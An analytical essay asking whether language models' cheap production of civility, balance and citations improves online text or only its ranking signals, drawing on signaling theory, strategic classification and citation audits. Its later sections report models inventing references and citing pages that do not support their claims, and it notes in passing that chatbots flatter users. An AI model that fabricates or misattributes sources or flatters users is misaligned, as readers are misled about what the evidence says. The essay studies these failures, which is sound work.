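# Does cheap production of balance, civility and citations make online text better, or only make it look better?

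## What do the optimists claim, and what would count as real quality?

Construct-based ranking orders posts, comments or web pages by an estimate of some social or epistemic quality, such as fairness, civility or trustworthiness. Most platforms instead order text by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, shares and replies it attracts. Perrigo points out in *The AI That Could Heal a Divided Internet* that this favours whatever provokes an emotional response. Some researchers and companies have therefore tried to include such qualities in the ranking formula. But nobody can observe fairness directly. It is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that has to be measured through signs, and a ranking system has to find those signs in the text.

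Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make any text look balanced, civil and well sourced at almost no cost. Critics expect ranking systems to promote text that only looks good. Optimists answer that model-written text may really be more balanced, more polite and better sourced than what people usually post, in which case a system that promotes it is working as intended.

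### Two systems that rank by quality

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) starts from a scale that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes in people. The scale has eight variables, including partisan animosity (dislike of the other party's supporters), support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The paper turns each variable into a rule for rating posts, with 1 for no sign of the attitude, 2 for some and 3 for a strong presence. The eight ratings add up to a score between 8 and 24, and the feed puts posts with high scores at the bottom.

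Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then rated posts using prompts that contained the same coding rules. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical rank order. In experiments with 1,380 and later 558 American partisans, moving high-scoring posts down the feed reduced readers' partisan animosity by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was the same size whether people or GPT-4 had rated the posts.

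To score partisan animosity, for example, raters checked each post for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got a 1, a post with one got a 2, and a post with both got a 3. A false accusation written in calm, impersonal prose would therefore get a 1, the best possible score on this component. Other components depend more on what a post advocates, so a post that endorses violence would still score badly on those even if its tone were calm.

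Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built the other system. Its Perspective API is a free service that automatically scores comments, at first for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. In April 2024 Jigsaw added what it called bridging attributes. Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) lists them: nuance, curiosity, personal stories, reasoning, and respect, defined as showing "deference or appreciation".

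Jigsaw's own researchers tested the idea on readers in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024). They showed 460 American news readers ten comments from under a *New York Times* political op-ed. One group saw the newspaper's own order, while the others saw the top comments for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. (The team had also explored classifiers for nuance and respect, but those performed less well at the time.) With constructive comments on top, average ratings rose from 1.89 to 2.35 for trustworthiness and from 2.13 to 2.69 for informativeness. These ratings are readers' impressions, and the experiment did not check whether the comments that seemed trustworthy were right. The constructive comments also tended to be longer, which some readers took as a sign of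 thought and others found exhausting.

Jigsaw is closing the service, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research on language and language models. The method will still be usable after the service closes, because a general-purpose model can rate text from a prompt, as GPT-4 did for Jia's team.

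We can't learn much from either experiment about writers who try to score well on the classifiers. The Facebook posts dated from January 2023, the comments came from ordinary newspaper readers, and nobody had written either with these classifiers in mind.

### Markers and substance

Suppose that someone posts the following in a neighbourhood group (the post and the review it mentions are invented):

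> I see why shop owners worry about losing the parking spaces, and it's a fair concern. But the city's 2022 transport review found that sales went up on streets that got a bus lane.

A classifier can detect the post's polite phrasing, its statement of the other side's view and its reference to a source. Each of these is a marker, a visible feature that people or machines take as a sign of an underlying quality. That quality is the substance. The post would look the same whether or not the 2022 review contains the finding attributed to it, and whether parking is the shop owners' best objection or only the easiest one to answer.

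Markers such as citations are useful in a ranking formula because they correlate with substance. Someone who mentioned a transport review had usually found one, and most people would not spend an evening doing that. Decoupling is the loss of this correlation, so that posts with a marker are no longer much more likely to have substance than posts without it. This can happen even if most posts with citations are good.

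Language models make decoupling possible because a person can now produce the bus-lane post with one line of instruction, without ever having heard of the review. Perspective, which comment sections used to find civil contributors, also helped to shape the models that can now write the comments. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports, from an interview with Jigsaw's engineering lead Lucy Vasserman, that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. A comment from such a model would probably get a low toxicity score on any subject, whether or not its argument is sound.

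### The reply at full strength

Optimists compare a chatbot's two sentences on bus lanes with the posts in a typical feed, rather than with a careful newspaper article, beside which they look thin. Many of those posts cite nothing, and insults are common. A 2024 audit by Milli and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged content hostile to the other side, compared with a chronological feed. Even the *New York Times* comments in the Jigsaw experiment, which had already passed moderation, struck one reader as "unreasonably hateful" in their original order. On this view, a model does not have to be very good to raise the standard.

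The most discussed version of this argument is the philosopher Dan Williams's essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with the word "technocratising" for what chatbots do to public debate. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the crowd, and that models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams thinks models can even improve on human experts, because they use encyclopaedic knowledge to answer odd personal questions, stay patient with sceptics and do not condescend. He grants that models make things up and flatter their users but, according to the website AI Productivity, argues that they only have to beat the realistic alternative, a feed driven by engagement.

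Easier production also helps people who were careful all along. A nurse who knows the evidence on a drug but writes slowly, or in her third language, used to lose out to people who wrote fluent nonsense. Now she can add the references and the courteous tone in a minute. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) concede that generative AI can make misinformation look more professional, with the right tone and "scientific looking references". But they argue that reliable news outlets can use the same tools, and that people read far more reliable content than misleading content. They calculate from earlier work that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

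That ratio is reassuring about fake news, but it is less relevant to ranking, where much of the text is neither reliable journalism nor outright misinformation but something like the bus-lane post, plausible and perhaps half supported. Simon and colleagues say they largely set aside the worry that well-meaning users will get plausible but wrong text from chatbots. They see no clear route by which such errors would spread and do serious harm. For citations, however, these errors are the most important failure. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with healthy media.

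The optimists' boldest claim is that models have the quality as well as its signs, and they have some data to support it. In a March 2026 *Financial Times* column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested the leading chatbots using a large survey of American political opinion. All of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones, and this held on average even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. The chatbots expressed almost no agreement with claims about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which people who post on social media endorse more often than the general population does.

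Matthews gives a similar example in *Pro-social media*. After a federal immigration agent shot a driver in Minneapolis, conservative users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered no, which was not what they had hoped to hear. Matthews calls chatbots a "converging" medium, like American network television in the 1960s. He acknowledges that the networks' consensus was narrow, and that in 1961 CBS fired Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the civil rights activists who challenged segregation on buses. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* similarly argues that chatbots' mistakes lean towards mainstream consensus rather than the fringe, but adds that a shared picture of reality need not be true. Williams also grants that expert opinion is often biased and wrong.

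So agreement with experts is itself a kind of marker of quality. It is an excellent marker for claims about vaccines, but a poorer one for questions that divide experts or for claims about what is on page 40 of a transport review.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots answering people who want to know something, while ranking deals with posts in a feed, which often come from people who have already made up their minds and want help putting their view well. Marginal Revolution's *Might AI possibly boost social trust?* (2023) lists as a strength that users can always ask a model for the opposing view. But they can also ask for only one side, in a balanced tone. The Argument concedes in a footnote that a model will supply the strongest case for or against any position, true or not. Good default answers are therefore weak evidence about text that people request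 to support a position.

### Averages, markers and readers

The reply tends to conflate three claims: that the average text gets better, that the marker still identifies the better texts, and that readers end up better informed. One of these can be true while another is false, as the following invented figures show. In this example, a post is sound if its source supports it, and models raise the number of sound posts but also add a citation to nearly every post.

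| Out of 100 posts | Before cheap citations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound posts | 50 | 60 |
| Sound posts with a citation | 30 | 57 |
| Unsound posts with a citation | 10 | 36 |
| Share of cited posts that are sound | 75% | 61% |

The average has improved, from 50 sound posts to 60. But a reader whose feed shows only posts with citations is worse off, because 75% of the posts she saw used to be sound and now 61% are. Seeing a citation used to justify raising her estimate that a post is sound from 50% to 75%. Now it justifies raising it only from 60% to 61%, so the citation has lost nearly all its signal value. She would break even only if about 74% of all posts were sound. The optimist can point out from the same table, though, that the ranking used to miss 20 sound posts because they had no citation, and now misses three.

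Researchers testing the claim about averages would need to give people who know the subject human and model-written texts on the same questions, without saying which is which, and have them check the cited sources rather than just count them. If the people who turn to models are mostly those who used to write with care, the model-written texts should be compared with what those people wrote before, not with the average post.

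Testing the claim about markers requires a mixed pool of texts from before and after models became common, with independent grades for substance. Researchers could then measure the gap in quality between texts with the marker and texts without it. The correlation of 0.75 that Jia and colleagues report shows that GPT-4 applies the coding rules much as people do, but it cannot replace this test, because if the rules reward a calm tone, both people and GPT-4 will give calm texts higher scores. The theory of strategic classification studies how people then adapt to a scoring rule.

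To find out whether readers end up better informed, researchers would need to assign people to different feeds at random and later test what they know. Jia's team measured feelings about the other party and Jigsaw's measured impressions of a comment section, so neither tested readers' knowledge. Such an experiment is feasible. Scientific American describes a browser tool that let researchers re-rank participants' real social media feeds without the platform's approval and record how sad or angry people felt while scrolling. The same design could include a quiz on the facts some weeks later.

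The optimists' best argument also counts against this claim. Simon and colleagues argue that extra misinformation changes little because demand limits how much of it people consume. Plenty already exists, most people read little of it, and attention is finite. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) find that the large effects many had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. But if a flood of bad text barely affects readers, it is hard to see why a flood of good text should improve them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, makes roughly that argument and predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits of exposure more than it changes how they understand politics.

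Because attention is finite, how a feed ranks posts also matters more. According to Simon and colleagues, the main limit on misinformation is the difficulty of reaching people, since it was already easy to make. If a feed promotes courteous, balanced, well-referenced posts, anyone who can make their posts look that way can reach people more easily.

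## When does producing the marker also produce the quality?

An employer choosing among job applicants has much the same problem as a ranking system. She cannot see how productive someone will be, only what the application contains, and applicants can change part of that to suit her. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) called the alterable parts signals and argued that she can learn from them only if they are harder for less productive applicants to acquire. If a signal is equally hard for everyone to acquire, everyone makes the same choice about whether to acquire it, and the employer learns nothing.

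In his numerical example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in the other is worth 2. Reaching an education level of *y* costs workers in the first group *y* and those in the second half as much, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it earns a worker an extra 1. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, that extra 1 is worth the cost only for the more productive group. Only they reach the threshold, and the employer's experience with the people she hires confirms her rule. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, and it is informative only because it costs the less productive workers more.

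A citation in an online post used to work similarly. Someone who had read a review of bus lanes could mention it in a minute, while someone who hadn't would have to find a source or make one up. Language models have made citing easier for both, but that doesn't by itself ruin the signal. If education in Spence's example became a hundred times cheaper for both groups, the employer could raise her threshold from 1.5 to 150 and tell them apart as well as before. A signal fails when both groups can produce it equally easily, because any threshold that attracts the productive group then attracts the other group too.

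An online platform can't demand a hundred times as many references and courtesies, because a post has room for only so many. Typing an instruction to write a balanced paragraph with sources also takes the same time whether or not the person knows the subject. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that tailored job applications lost their value as signals in much this way.

Still, signaling takes money and effort, which people save when the signals disappear. With an education threshold of 1.5, Spence's productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. If the groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups are better off. The nurse who knows the evidence but writes slowly was also spending effort on a signal. But in Spence's example total output is the same whoever gets which wage, whereas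 ranking is meant to sort posts, and a reader with ten minutes to spare is better off when the sound ones come first.

### When some people are better at gaming

The workers in Spence's model differ in only one way, but real writers also differ in how good they are at pleasing a ranking system and how much they care to. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's natural action, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, from her gaming ability, which is how easily she can do more than that. As the stakes rise or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

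Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) puts this into a formula, with web search as one of its examples:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *x* is what a search engine measures about a website, *η* is the site's real relevance, *γ* is the owner's gaming ability, *β* is the weight the ranking gives *x*, and *m* is how easy *x* is to manipulate in general. Language models raise *m*. If relevance and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and the search engine re-estimates *β* until it stops changing, the formula implies that relevance accounts for about 68% of the variation in *x* when *m* is 1 and about 40% when *m* is 3.

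The loss comes from differences in gaming ability. If every site owner had the same ability, every *x* would be too high by the same amount, and the search engine could subtract that amount. Language models may well even out these differences, since almost anyone can use one. But this helps little when a marker is either present or absent, because once every post has a citation, having one no longer distinguishes one post from another.

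Frankel and Kartik advise giving manipulable data less weight than the statistics seem to justify. In their illustration, a designer who keeps re-estimating settles on a weight of 0.7 but would do better to commit to 0.6. People then game less, and the data become more informative. A fresh estimate would now be 0.75, but the designer has to stay at 0.6. A dominant search engine can keep to the lower weight, but in a competitive market, a firm that underuses its data puts itself at a disadvantage.

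Manipulation doesn't always make a signal worse. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on Brazil, compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the entrance exam, which is consistent with wealthy students preparing for it. Yet the entrance exam scores predicted university performance better than the low-stakes scores did. This can happen when the people who are best at gaming a signal also tend to have more of the quality it is supposed to indicate. For references in posts about bus lanes, this would require well-informed people to be much more eager than others to have a model add them, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

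Frankel and Kartik also assume that manipulation produces nothing of value, which is exactly what the optimists dispute.

### Gaming or improvement

Computer scientists call the study of how people react to scoring rules strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models the problem as a game between someone who builds a classifier and the people it classifies. It defines gaming as the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", bring an unintended advantage. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that people who become more deserving of a good score aren't gaming the rule, and that some reactions correct the system's mistakes. The nurse corrects such a mistake when she adds references to advice that was already sound. Her advice gets no better, but a system that used to rank it too low can now rank it correctly.

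Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can get people to improve instead of gaming it. They imagine a teacher who grades a test and some homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study. An hour of cheating counts for 3 towards the test and an hour of copying counts for 3 towards the homework, while an hour of studying counts for only 2 towards each. Studying raises either grade more slowly, but it raises both at once. Getting the same result dishonestly would take 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. Because that is longer than an hour, the teacher can weight the two grades so that the student does best by only studying.

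Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a scoring rule can induce a given kind of effort unless people can replace it with a smaller amount of some other effort that raises every measured feature at least as much. When no such replacement exists, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the effort. They suggest that a review site could apply this by ranking restaurants on both ratings and visits. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both ratings and visits.

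If a platform rewarded citations, balance and civility together, reading up on a subject might be the most efficient way for a writer without a language model to score well on all three. But a language model produces all three from a single instruction. Suppose an hour of research adds 2 to each marker and an hour of prompting adds 20. Six minutes of prompting can then replace the hour of research. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, no scoring rule that only rewards having more of these markers can make research the better choice, however the platform weights them, and adding a fourth marker that the model can produce just as easily doesn't change that. The platform would need to measure something that research improves and prompting doesn't, such as whether the source supports the claim.

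This argument is about writers who care only about their score, but many people who post online have other reasons to get things right. They also may not know what the platform rewards. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully understand the classifier, or how the features affect one another. Not knowing the formula is less of an obstacle now, because someone who asks a model for a fair and well-sourced post will get most of the markers even if they don't know that any platform rewards them. Kleinberg and Raghavan also don't expect secrecy to help much, because people can infer a rule from its decisions, and insiders who already know it gain an advantage over everyone else.

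### Why the correlation isn't enough

The teacher in the classroom example knows that studying leads to learning. The people who run a platform usually know much less about its markers. They may have found that posts with citations tend to be sounder, but they can't tell from that what will happen when they start rewarding citations.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as the average quality after people have adapted to a rule, minus the average quality before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. One example in the paper is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The company's records could look the same whether contributing makes people better programmers or better programmers are simply more likely to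 contribute. In the second case, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will be no more skilled than before.

The same two explanations apply to citations. Looking for a source may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to look for sources. An archive of old posts would show a correlation in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could reliably design rules that lead to improvement could thereby work out which features cause which, and observational data alone generally can't reveal that. They claim only that designers are unlikely to succeed without some causal reasoning. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later work that gets this causal knowledge from experiments or from changes in people's behaviour after a classifier is published. A platform could do something similar by rewarding citations in some randomly chosen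 forums and checking whether the claims there became more accurate.

A rule that rewards a marker with no effect on quality can still encourage improvement, if the easiest way to get the marker also improves quality. This matters a good deal for language models. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which changing two features together takes less effort than changing one alone. The rule rewards only the feature that doesn't affect quality, but people change both because that is easier, and so they improve.

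To find a reference for a claim about bus lanes, most people used to have to read something about bus lanes, and some of them presumably discovered that they were wrong. Now a model can supply the reference without the user reading anything. So a rule that rewards citations could have improved posts in 2015 and could now produce only more citations, even if neither the rule nor people's motives had changed.

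The optimists could reply that a model with a search tool does the reading for the user, and may report that the evidence contradicts the user's claim. If the user then changes the claim to fit the evidence, the post improves even though the user has read very little. Whether this happens depends on how the model finds its sources and what the user asked for, so theory can't settle it.

### Markers that are part of the quality

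No experiment is needed to show that deleting the insults from a comment makes it less insulting. The absence of insults is a constitutive marker, meaning one that is itself part of the quality. A citation is mostly an indicative marker, because it points to something outside the text.

Measurement theory has a similar distinction between formative and reflective indicators. Formative indicators make up the thing that researchers want to measure. Income, education and occupation make up socioeconomic status, so a person who gets a large pay rise gains some status. Reflective indicators are effects of the thing measured. A thermometer reading reflects a patient's temperature, and a child who holds the thermometer against a lamp raises the reading without developing a fever. In Miller and colleagues' causal terms, income is a cause of status, while the thermometer reading is an effect of temperature.

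The parallel is imperfect because leaving out insults is part of what people mean by civility, whereas practice might make someone a better programmer. People can also mean different things by civility. Perspective's definition of toxicity, for instance, includes how likely a comment is to drive someone out of a discussion, which depends on readers as well as on the wording.

Of the three markers, civility comes closest to being the quality it signals. When a model rewrites an angry comment politely, it spares the recipient the insults, even if the writer is as angry as before. But readers also take politeness as a sign that the writer will listen to a reply, and those who respond for that reason may find that the writer only wanted to win.

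Stating the other side of a real dispute gives a text only part of what balance requires. The text can't be balanced without it, but the writer may still choose the weakest objection or describe it unfairly. How much space each side deserves also depends on evidence outside the text. Where that evidence strongly favours one position, a model that gives the other equal standing makes the text worse by creating false balance.

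Citations mostly indicate quality rather than produce it. If a post attributes a finding to a transport review, the citation is accurate only if the review contains that finding. A model can change the claim to match the source, or find a better source, but it can't make the original citation accurate by polishing the sentence around it. Citing a real document does add a little quality in itself, because it gives readers somewhere to check the claim, which an invented reference doesn't.

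Models seem most likely to produce the quality along with the marker when the marker is civil wording, and least likely when it is citations, at least if nobody checks the sources. For balance, it depends on the subject.

### A thousand posts

We can calculate how much less reliable an indicative marker becomes when it is easy to produce. Suppose 500 of 1,000 posts are sound, and the marker appears on 80% of the sound posts and 20% of the unsound ones. Then 400 sound posts and 100 unsound posts have the marker, so 80% of marked posts are sound.

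Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, works for any mix of posts. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a post with the marker is sound equal the odds before anyone looks at the marker, multiplied by the rate of the marker among sound posts divided by its rate among unsound posts. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the multiplier is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

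The table shows what happens to the invented posts as the numbers change.

| Situation | Sound posts out of 1,000 | Sound posts with marker | Unsound posts with marker | Share of marked posts that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap writing | 500 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The marker becomes cheap for everyone | 500 | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The same, and more posts are sound | 600 | 95% | 90% | 61% |
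| Break-even | about 790 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| The marker becomes cheap only for sound posts | 500 | 95% | 20% | 83% |

When everyone can produce the marker easily, the multiplier drops from 4 to about 1.06, and readers can learn almost nothing from the marker. If the same tools also increase the number of sound posts by 100, the share recovers only to 61%. As with the cited posts in the earlier table, the average post is better but the ranking is worse.

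About 79% of all posts would have to be sound before a reader who sees only marked posts gets back to a feed that is 80% sound. That is nearly 300 more sound posts than at the start. Her feed would recover because writing in general had improved, and ranking by the marker would still barely help, since she would see almost as many sound posts if the platform chose them at random.

The break-even point depends heavily on how many unsound posts have the marker. If half of them have it, instead of 90%, about 68% of all posts need to be sound for the reader to break even. With 600 sound posts, the reader is no worse off than before if the marker appears on at most about 36% of the unsound ones. So an optimist who can show a moderate rise in quality must also show that the marker has remained fairly rare on unsound posts.

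A missing marker can still help identify unsound posts after the marker's presence has stopped being informative. In the case with 600 sound posts out of 1,000, 70 posts have no marker, and only 30 of those (43%) are sound, compared with 60% of all posts. A platform could reasonably move those 70 posts down the feed, but it would have little basis for ordering the other 930.

In the table's last row, sound writers use the marker as often as they do when it is easy for everyone to produce, but the rate among unsound posts stays at 20%. The share of marked posts that are sound rises to 83%, even though no post has improved. Making the marker easier to produce therefore does harm only when it becomes easier to add to unsound posts too. A writing tool that added a citation only after finding a passage that supported the claim would come close to this case, because its users would get the marker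 with almost no effort when they were right and would have to look elsewhere for it when they were wrong.

A purely constitutive marker is the extreme case, because the marker is the quality itself. If a platform's only goal is comments without insults, the share of comments with the marker that also have the quality stays at 100%, however easy polite writing becomes.

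## Do the citations in model-written text support the claims they are attached to?

Models with web search can read pages before they answer, so they might come close to citing only pages they have found to support a claim. But the reader sees only the links, and some errors in them take much more work to discover than others.

The 2022 transport review cited in the invented bus-lane post may not exist, may be about rail fares, or may cover bus lanes and shops without reporting any rise in sales. Even if it does report one, whoever wrote the post may never have looked at it. A citation therefore has to pass four tests: the source exists, it is on the topic, it contains the claim (support), and the writer drew on it (use). A program can check existence in a second, and a reader can usually judge the topic from a headline. Checking support requires reading the source, and checking use requires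 knowing how the text was written.

### Sources that don't exist

Models sometimes cite web addresses that lead nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate pages that had gone offline from pages that had probably never existed. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy from any date. By this measure, the ten systems they compared on a set of research questions invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited. The highest rate came from a Google deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and then writes a long report. It cited 113 addresses per question. The measure isn't exact, because a real page that went offline before the archive copied it also counts as invented.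 The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dead links are also the easiest failure to repair. When Rao and colleagues let three models call a link checker, confirmed dead links fell below 1% of the total. But dead links are the only failure a reader can notice without reading anything, so repairing them makes a report look more reliable even if its claims are no better supported.

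Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched for invented sources on a far larger scale, auditing about 2.5 million biomedical papers, and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 one paper in 2,828 cited at least one non-existent work. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and over the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the total as 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000.

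Topaz's team compared each reference with the database record for its PubMed identifier, then searched four databases for the titles that didn't match. Of the references the software flagged, 91% were flagged correctly. Nobody knows how many it missed. According to Practical Neurology, the audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier. This omission probably matters a lot, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own and is included in the audit only if a person or software has attached one to it.

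Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much higher numbers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. A small share of titles had always failed to match anything because of garbled formatting or obscure sources, so the team subtracted the rate of failed matches from before language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science, law and the humanities.

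Zhao and colleagues' widely quoted figure of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is an estimated total, and the individual fakes have not all been identified. It adds up the four collections and assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. Their rate for PubMed Central is roughly twenty times what Topaz's figures imply for the end of 2025. Topaz's method must miss many invented references, while Zhao's would count too many if anything besides language models had made titles harder to match since 2023. Zhao and colleagues do find higher rates in papers whose wording suggests that a model helped to write them. Topaz's team also names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible cause.

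Subtracting a baseline is sensible because most references that look fake are not. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI. Automated checks had failed to confirm 939 of them, but the paper attributes 78.5% of those failures to badly extracted text and only about 5% to citations of papers that probably don't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on research into computing education, traces most suspicious references to ordinary errors and confirms 30 invented references in 14 papers. Some untraceable references also predate ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a reference from a 2022 security conference to a paper that does not appear in the proceedings cited.

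Invented references are more common in computer science conference papers than in biomedicine. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked accepted papers from four conferences. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed the check, but in 2025 about one paper in twenty at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. The study also counted real titles with largely wrong author lists, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Topaz's. Nature (2026) reports an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers at three conferences, in which the share with at least one possibly invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

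In nearly all these collections, more than 99% of references are to works that exist. Made-up references this rare would hardly reduce a citation's value as a signal. Authors must be removing most of the references that models make up, since Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they produced.

Invented references do bear on the use test, however, because nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. Each one marks a place where an author accepted a citation without opening it. Zhao and colleagues found many papers with one or two invented references among mostly real ones, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to a few careless people. Reviewers rarely catch them. Of the unmatched references in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% were still there in the published version. Authors who accepted invented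 references presumably accepted some real ones without opening them too, and a database lookup wouldn't reveal which.

### Working links to relevant pages

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) tested whether cited pages existed, were on topic and supported the claims attached to them. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had each write reports with links on a range of research questions. A program then split every report into sentences and paired each sentence with the next link, so several sentences could share one link. The team fetched each linked page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the support test if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain.

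The paper calls the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the linked page supports the sentence. A true sentence fails if its link is wrong, and a false sentence passes if the linked page contains the same error.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
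| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
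| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Every link in the GPT-5.4 reports led to a working page, and 94% of the linked pages were on the right subject, but fewer than half supported the sentence that cited them. The three open-source models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, mostly failed to produce reports with citations, so their percentages are based on very few reports.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above its predecessor. These results give little reason to expect the next release to fix the problem.

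The support figures may be too low. Pairing a link with every sentence before it penalises a model for sentences that the link was not meant to support. Onweller and colleagues also cut each page to 5,000 characters, well under a thousand words, for the topic judgment. They don't report whether they did the same for the support judgment, but if they did, a finding further down the page would count as missing. They calibrated the judging model by checking 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they report no rate of agreement with people. The paper gives the number of questions as 130, but the shares of questions on which the models produced a valid report (96.7%, 83.3% and 16.7%, for example) are what 30 questions per model would give.

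None of this easily explains the gap between the share of citations that are on topic and the share that support their claims, which is 19 points for the best model and 46 for GPT-5.4. The same judge scored all the models under the same rules, and one still reached 77%, so much of the shortfall must come from the models.

The models' citations supported their claims less often when the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool uses. With 2 uses, the linked pages supported about 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Opus 4.6's. Those shares fell to 46% and 74% with 10 uses, and to 17% and 58% with 150. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine.

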